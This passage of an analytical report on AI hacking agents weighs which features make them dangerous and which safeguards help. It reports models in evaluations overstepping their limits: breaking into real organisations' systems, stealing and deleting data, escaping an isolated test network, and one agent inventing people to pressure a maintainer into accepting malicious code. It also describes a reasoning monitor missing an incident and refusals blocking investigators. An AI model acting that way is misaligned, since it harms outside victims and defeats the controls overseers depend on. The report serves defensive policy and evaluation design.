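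Changing the model while keeping the rest of the system was not an ablation, because the commercial models never did the attack work. Nobody can say how much better they would have done at it. The change does show that refusals can hinder an attacker even when they don't stop the attack.

The operator had told the agents not to interrupt with questions. The agents made frequent mistakes and produced more information than one person could easily handle. They also skipped a military base in Honduras because they judged it outside their task, although the operator might well have wanted it. They had plans and plenty of independence, but didn't know enough about what the operator wanted.

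### Which features attackers used

The table compares the cases by feature. "Unknown" means that the available evidence doesn't settle the matter.

| Case | Terminal use | Retrieval | Planning | Number of agents | Human direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Several | Chose targets, approved main steps |
| 14 companies | Probably | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Vague instructions |
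| Artex consoles | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Several per console | Set goals, checked progress |
| Vapor Panda, using Artex | Yes | Unknown | Yes, with shared information | Unknown, in a hierarchy | One person directed the agents |
| CyberStrikeAI in Japan | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, as a repeatable workflow | 44 | Unknown |
| Twelve-agent system | Unknown | Unknown | Divided by role | 12 | One operator, who discouraged questions |

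Most of these agents could run tools and had some form of planning, like the most successful agents in experiments. None of the cases provides clear evidence about browser control. Retrieval is also hard to detect, because a victim's records show what an agent did but not what it read beforehand.

Two other cases show agents using supplied knowledge. Check Point Research describes an intruder who kept penetration-testing notes in a coding agent's context across sessions, and the agent's later actions were consistent with them. Palo Alto Networks studied an autonomous agent whose own research led it to switch to more valuable vulnerabilities, but the campaign still had little impact.

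Planning is common in these cases partly because Artex and similar systems include it. An operator who downloads Artex gets its planner whether or not it helps, so how often planning appears is weak evidence that it makes the attacks work.

### Why the cases can't rank the features

None of these cases includes a comparison with the same attack minus one of the features. Nobody knows whether Vapor Panda would have reached fewer ministries with a single agent in a simple loop, or whether an ordinary scanner would have found the same weaknesses. Rohlf criticized the 2024 website experiment for having no scanner for comparison, and that criticism applies even more strongly here.

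Investigators also see an unusual sample of attackers. Check Point, in a text published by IT Voice, says that every operation in one of its reports was discovered through an attacker's error or an AI provider's monitoring, and none through the victim's own controls. Palo Alto Networks could study an autonomous agent only because the agent accidentally put its own files on a public server. McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, report that Artex exposed its console to the internet by default and that many operators never restricted access to it. A careful operator of the same software would be much harder to find, so the published cases probably make attackers look more careless than they are.

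Security companies, which sell protection against the attacks they describe, then choose which of these discoveries to publish. A campaign that used 44 agents or had a foreign ministry among its victims makes a better report than an agent that scanned a thousand websites and found nothing. Reports rarely include failed attacks unless the same operator also succeeded somewhere.

The number of published cases can also rise faster than the number of attacks. McCarthy and Ramati, of the cloud security company Wiz, count 20 more related incidents disclosed in about three weeks of November 2026. Some of that increase may come from investigators learning to recognise Artex activity. But Wiz also received three times as many requests for help with incidents, which is harder to explain by better labelling alone.

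Investigators can also mistake shared software for a shared attacker. McCarthy and Ramati warn that attacks with Artex come from many unrelated operators, and the software has hundreds of modified copies. Two attacks that used Artex may have involved different models and planner versions.

### Availability, speed and skill

Despite these limits, the cases show that hacking agents are easy to get. Artex's developer withdrew the public code on October 8, 2026, after reports of misuse, but copies and modified versions remained. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers identified 8,427 exposed consoles by their internet addresses, about 90% first seen after the withdrawal.

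The 8,427 addresses are not a count of attackers, because one operator can use several addresses and some consoles may belong to companies testing their own systems. The count also misses consoles behind firewalls. The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) reports a narrower estimate, which covers servers that investigators suspect of involvement in attacks since October. Most of them hosted Artex or similar tools.

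According to Sabin, Amazon found that hackers used Artex to steal access to AI models, then used that access to run further attacks. In AISI's tests, agents got further with larger token budgets, so stolen access could make attacks more effective as well as cheaper.

The evidence on speed is also fairly strong. The FBI reports that some Artex intrusions went from first targeting an organisation to privileged access in under three hours, though these were the fast cases rather than the average. The agents generate a lot of suspicious traffic, which should help defenders notice them, but a defender who takes a day to respond to an alert may be too late. Good defences still matter, since the FBI also reports that security software blocked some attempts to move between machines.

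Running many attacks at once may help attackers more than speed does. TrustedSec's *Accuracy Through Volume of Fire* argues that these systems succeed through persistence and the number of things they try, not through new exploits. In 2024, Fang and colleagues' agent found a flaw in one of about 50 live websites, a rate of 2%. If an operator had the same rate of success against 200 independent targets, the expected number of successes would be four, and the chance of at least one would be

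1 − (1 − 0.02)^200 ≈ 0.98

An agent that fails 98% of the time can still be good enough for a criminal who will take any victim, though it is little use against a particular target. This may be why operators put up with agents that make so many mistakes. Real targets aren't independent, so the chance of breaching at least one of them is probably lower than it would be if they were.

The case of the 14-company intruder and the FBI's assessment of Artex both suggest that people with little expertise can now start attacks that used to require it. Lotem Finkelstein of Check Point told Help Net Security in *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it’s doing the break-in* (2026) that the "expertise barrier that separated capable attackers from the rest is disappearing".

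Profiting from an attack seems to take more than agents that can find serious vulnerabilities. The cryptocurrency campaign had such agents, and its operator left them alone, but it made no money. Some of the people behind these cases were also skilled. The third operator in TrendAI's analysis was experienced, and the one in Taiwan had assembled a system that Acronis says many professionals would like to build for their own work.

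## Which feature safeguards should restrict

Each of the four views about what makes hacking agents dangerous points to a different safeguard. If tools matter most, the people who run agents should limit what the agents can reach. If supplied knowledge matters most, security researchers should publish less about how to exploit flaws. If planning and the rest of the scaffold matter most, developers should stop giving hacking systems away. And if the model matters most, AI companies should control who uses their best models and for what.

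### Limiting tools and network access

A limit on tools doesn't depend on the model's judgement, because the software that carries out the model's requests can refuse them. Several tests in 2026 went wrong because no such limit restricted the agent's access to the internet.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during capture-the-flag tests. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September, after a wider search of its records. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes agents that also acted against real people and organisations during the institute's tests in July.

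| Tester and model | What the model had been told | Internet access | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | It had no internet access | Open by mistake | Broke into outside systems |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | It was in a simulation with no internet access | Open by mistake | Took a company's passwords and user data, and deleted records |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | The same | Open by mistake | Its malicious software ran on 15 real systems, and it got into a security company's database |
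| Anthropic, internal research model | The same | Open by mistake | Broke into a company's application, then stopped |
| AISI, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Nothing that ruled out using the internet against outsiders | Open on purpose | None that AISI could find |

In all five cases, the testers had turned off the filters that normally block hacking, because they wanted to measure what the models could do. None of Anthropic's prompts specified which systems were part of the exercise.

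AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It ran its challenge 122 times with seven models, and in ten of those runs an agent went beyond the test. Nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, a rate of 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed.

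Anthropic first blamed its incidents mainly on the faulty set-up, because the models had been told that nothing they could reach was real. Its September reassessment was more critical of the models. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model mostly kept attacking, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed AISI's test in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and found that the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results with other companies' models.

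A closed network would have helped in every case. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off as intended. AISI (2026) also concluded that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves. Better instructions would have helped in only some cases. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

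AI agents can escape even from a restricted network. In July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) reports that the environment limited outside access to an internal service for fetching software packages, and that the models got out through that service.

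Taking away an agent's terminal does little if its code interpreter can still reach the same files and servers. Limits on network connections, accounts and data apply whichever tool the agent uses. AISI is now building detailed network controls into its cyber ranges, and its staff have to justify internet access instead of getting it by default. Kok Tin Gan of the security company NyxLab similarly stressed to PBS the importance of what authority an agent has and which of its actions need approval.

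The main weakness of all these limits is that they only work if whoever runs the agent chooses to apply them, so they prevent accidents much better than deliberate attacks. A company can restrict its own coding agent and a laboratory can seal off its tests, but a criminal who downloads Artex will give it every permission it can use.

### Withholding details of vulnerabilities

Defenders read CVE descriptions to find out which of their programs are vulnerable and how urgently they need to install the patch. Publishing less would deprive them of some of this information, even though GPT-4's heavy dependence on the descriptions in the one-day study seems like a strong reason to do so.

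A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose a software maker releases a patch, attackers need *a* days to build a working exploit, and the owner of a system needs *d* days to install the patch. The system is exposed for *d* − *a* days, or not at all if the owner is faster. With invented but plausible numbers, the result depends on what gets published along with the patch:

| Published with the patch | Owner patches after | Attackers ready after | Days exposed |
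|---|---|---|---|
| No description | 30 days | 7 days | 23 |
| Description | 10 days | 3 days | 7 |
| Description and exploit code | 10 days | 1 day | 9 |

In this example, withholding the exploit code helps a little and withholding the description does a lot of harm. But for an owner who takes 30 days whatever anyone publishes, the description helps only the attacker, increasing exposure from 23 to 27 days.

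A patch alone can also reveal the flaw, because it shows which code the developers changed. In ExploitBench, for example, a test that Anthropic uses, the model receives a vulnerable version of V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' scripts, along with the patch, and has to produce a working exploit. Anyone can read the patches for open-source software. As models get better at this kind of work, *a* will fall with or without a description, and withholding the description will mostly slow down defenders.

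The case for withholding exploit code is stronger, because turning a flaw into a working exploit is still hard. In ExploitGym, a test Siddik cites, the agent receives an input that triggers a flaw and must produce a full exploit. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of 898 flaws (17%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (13%). An attacker with a published exploit can skip that work. This safeguard would tighten the existing custom of withholding working code, particularly ready-made attack templates like those that helped agents in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

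Safeguards can't usefully restrict general hacking guides, because the guides are widely available online and are in the models' training data. Recent models also gain less from rereading them.

### Limiting the release of scaffolds

A scaffold like Incalmo contains its developers' expertise, so anyone who downloads it can use that expertise even if they lack it themselves. If the developers keep it private, people who couldn't have built it can't use it.

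A public release is very hard to undo. The Chinese security company ThreatBook acquired CyberStrikeAI in late September 2026 and removed the open version, which attackers had used in Japan and elsewhere, on November 26. ThreatBook said that attackers were increasingly using such tools to work at a new speed and scale. It now offers only a closed edition to businesses it has verified. But The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that the project had more than 1,300 forks (separate copies) on GitHub before the removal, and that some independent copies are still available. Artex's developer had withdrawn its code in October and was no more successful.

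The withdrawal may have some effect over time, because the copies no longer receive ThreatBook's improvements and somebody has to keep them working with new models. ThreatBook also warned that copies may not be safe to use, but the warning will probably deter honest security teams more than criminals. The company gains if those teams buy the closed edition.

Singer and colleagues made the opposite choice and published all of Incalmo's code. They accept that attackers could use it, but argue that expert penetration tests cost too much for many organisations, that attackers already use language models, and that defenders should benefit too. They also argue that tools for finding bugs and building exploits have, over a long history, helped defenders more than attackers. Before publication, they told the leading AI companies about their results so the companies could watch for this kind of use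 or block it.

The historical argument may not apply to Incalmo, because a tool that finds bugs leaves its user to fix or exploit them, while Incalmo carries out the attack. A defender who runs Incalmo then has to repair everything it found, which can take weeks. But Incalmo works only with known flaws, and a criminal would have to add tools to use it on real networks. Publishing the code also lets other researchers check the results, which nobody outside the group could do for the 2024 website experiment.

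Some developers try to build a safeguard into the scaffold they release. In *Sage*, Van Tuyl (2026) presents an open-source assistant for penetration testers that plans its tasks but waits for a person to approve them. This helps a careful tester keep control, but it won't stop a criminal, who can remove the approval step from the source code.

Even if new releases stopped completely, attackers would still have ordinary programming agents such as Codex, which nobody is going to withdraw just because they are also good at hacking. Government agencies seem to be planning for hacking systems to remain available. Otto (2026) reports in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* that on December 1 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign partners published a guide to defending against systems like Artex. Switzerland, Italy and Germany issued similar alerts, which describe familiar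 attacks that now happen faster and reach more targets.

### Limiting access to the model

A company that runs a model on its own servers can see what people do with it and cut them off, but it can't do this with a scaffold that people have copied. For example, when Singer and colleagues compared existing hacking systems, they couldn't test OpenAI's GPT-5 or "o" models because a safeguard in OpenAI's public service blocked the attacks.

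The strictest limit is to withhold the model from the public. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this "differential access", where some users get a capability before others. The hope is that major technology companies will find and fix their security flaws before attackers have an equally capable model. However, Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, mentions reports that three people accessed the model without permission.

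Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released for general use in June, relies on filtering instead. Programs called classifiers check for hacking and other dangerous uses, and some requests go to a weaker model. Mythos 5, a model of the same class, stayed restricted. Access rules can also lock out defenders along with everyone else. Particle.news' *Five Eyes Warns Frontier AI Will Rapidly Raise Cyber Risk*, an aggregator's summary, says that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on June 12 to block users outside the country, and that Anthropic switched off both models worldwide because it couldn't check nationality in real time.

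Some evidence suggests that filters work. When Anthropic applied its safeguards to the records of its first three incidents, Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked all three, and a separate filter on dangerous actions in Claude Code would have blocked two. A monitor that read the model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's mistaken conclusion that the internet was simulated. Anthropic ran these tests itself on a few incidents it already knew about, and none of the agents was trying to get past a classifier, as a determined attacker would.

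Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers criminal and other harmful use that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, and in that case someone was training another model on its output to copy its abilities. This would be expected if the limits worked, but Fable 5 had been out for less than three months by the end of that period, and the report includes only selected cases that Anthropic detected. It also shows that people found harmful uses for the less capable models.

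Filters also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models, commercial models refused to analyse the attackers' commands and code because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Siddik treats this as a basic problem with filtering by content, since investigators and attackers may submit identical text. Checking who the user is, as ThreatBook and Anthropic do for their restricted products, avoids this problem but takes time that the victim of an attack may not have.

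Refusals can also cover only part of an attack. The consulting firm Booz Allen (2026), which ranks models by hacking ability, found that models that refused to carry out attacks would still help look for flaws in compiled software. That help is as useful to an attacker who has another model to carry out the attack as it is to defenders.

The most serious weakness of these safeguards is that they don't apply to a capable model that people can download and run on their own computers, where no company screens or monitors its use. Booz Allen's October update added one such model, the Chinese GLM-5.3-Flash, which scored 70 out of 100 for attacking a test network. The best American model scored 86, and the best Chinese score in September had been 47. Limits on the leading models can give defenders a head start, but these figures suggest it could be short.

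### Testing with strong scaffolds

Companies and governments decide which models need these safeguards largely by testing the models, and a test with a weak scaffold can make a dangerous model look safe. GPT-4o solved 43 tasks with InterCode's original scaffold and 79 with a better one. If a company had required safeguards for any model that solved at least 60 tasks, GPT-4o would have met that threshold only with the better scaffold.

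In Booz Allen's first ranking, in September 2026, each of 18 models controlled an attacking computer by issuing one command at a time, with no further scaffold. Claude Mythos came first and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that a Claude Sonnet model with an attack scaffold then "rivaled" Mythos. The firm concludes that testing a model alone "materially understates the risk".

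The conclusion is reasonable, but the example is thinner than it sounds. The firm's account of the finding gives no score and hardly describes the scaffold. Its index is the average of a score for finding flaws and a score for attacking a network. Mythos had 74 and 86, which gives 80. Sonnet 5 had 0 and 27. If the scaffold had raised Sonnet's attack score all the way to 86 and done nothing for its ability to find flaws, its index would have been

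(0 + 86) ÷ 2 = 43

which is a little over half of Mythos's. The scaffold probably closed the gap in attacking networks and not the gap in finding new flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, has a headline saying that cheap software "erased" the ranking, which is a lot to conclude from one model. Booz Allen itself says that it doesn't yet know how far Chinese and downloadable models would get with a good scaffold, and that is the combination many attackers use.

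The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to test their riskiest models with scaffolding and tools at least as good as the relevant attackers could manage, and similar to those the model will have in normal use. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) calls for the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also calls for suitable scaffolding, to allow for what other people will build around the model. All three documents leave the choice of scaffold to the company, which has an interest in a reassuring result and may not know what attackers will be using in six months.

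The token budget can matter as much as the scaffold. Tom's Hardware reports that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, and that AISI expected it to do better with more. So even that result is a minimum for what the model can do.

A test that follows this advice, with filters off, good tools, a large budget and realistic access, is much like the one that went wrong at AISI in July. Testers who make an agent as capable as possible can't count on it to stay inside the test environment. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside testers must meet before they run its unreleased models without filters, and it has added a deliberately misconfigured task with no legitimate solution to its own tests. Siddik recommends writing down what the agent may attack, listing every tool, password and network connection it will have, and checking those connections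 before the run. Someone should also be responsible for stopping the test if the agent leaves its limits.
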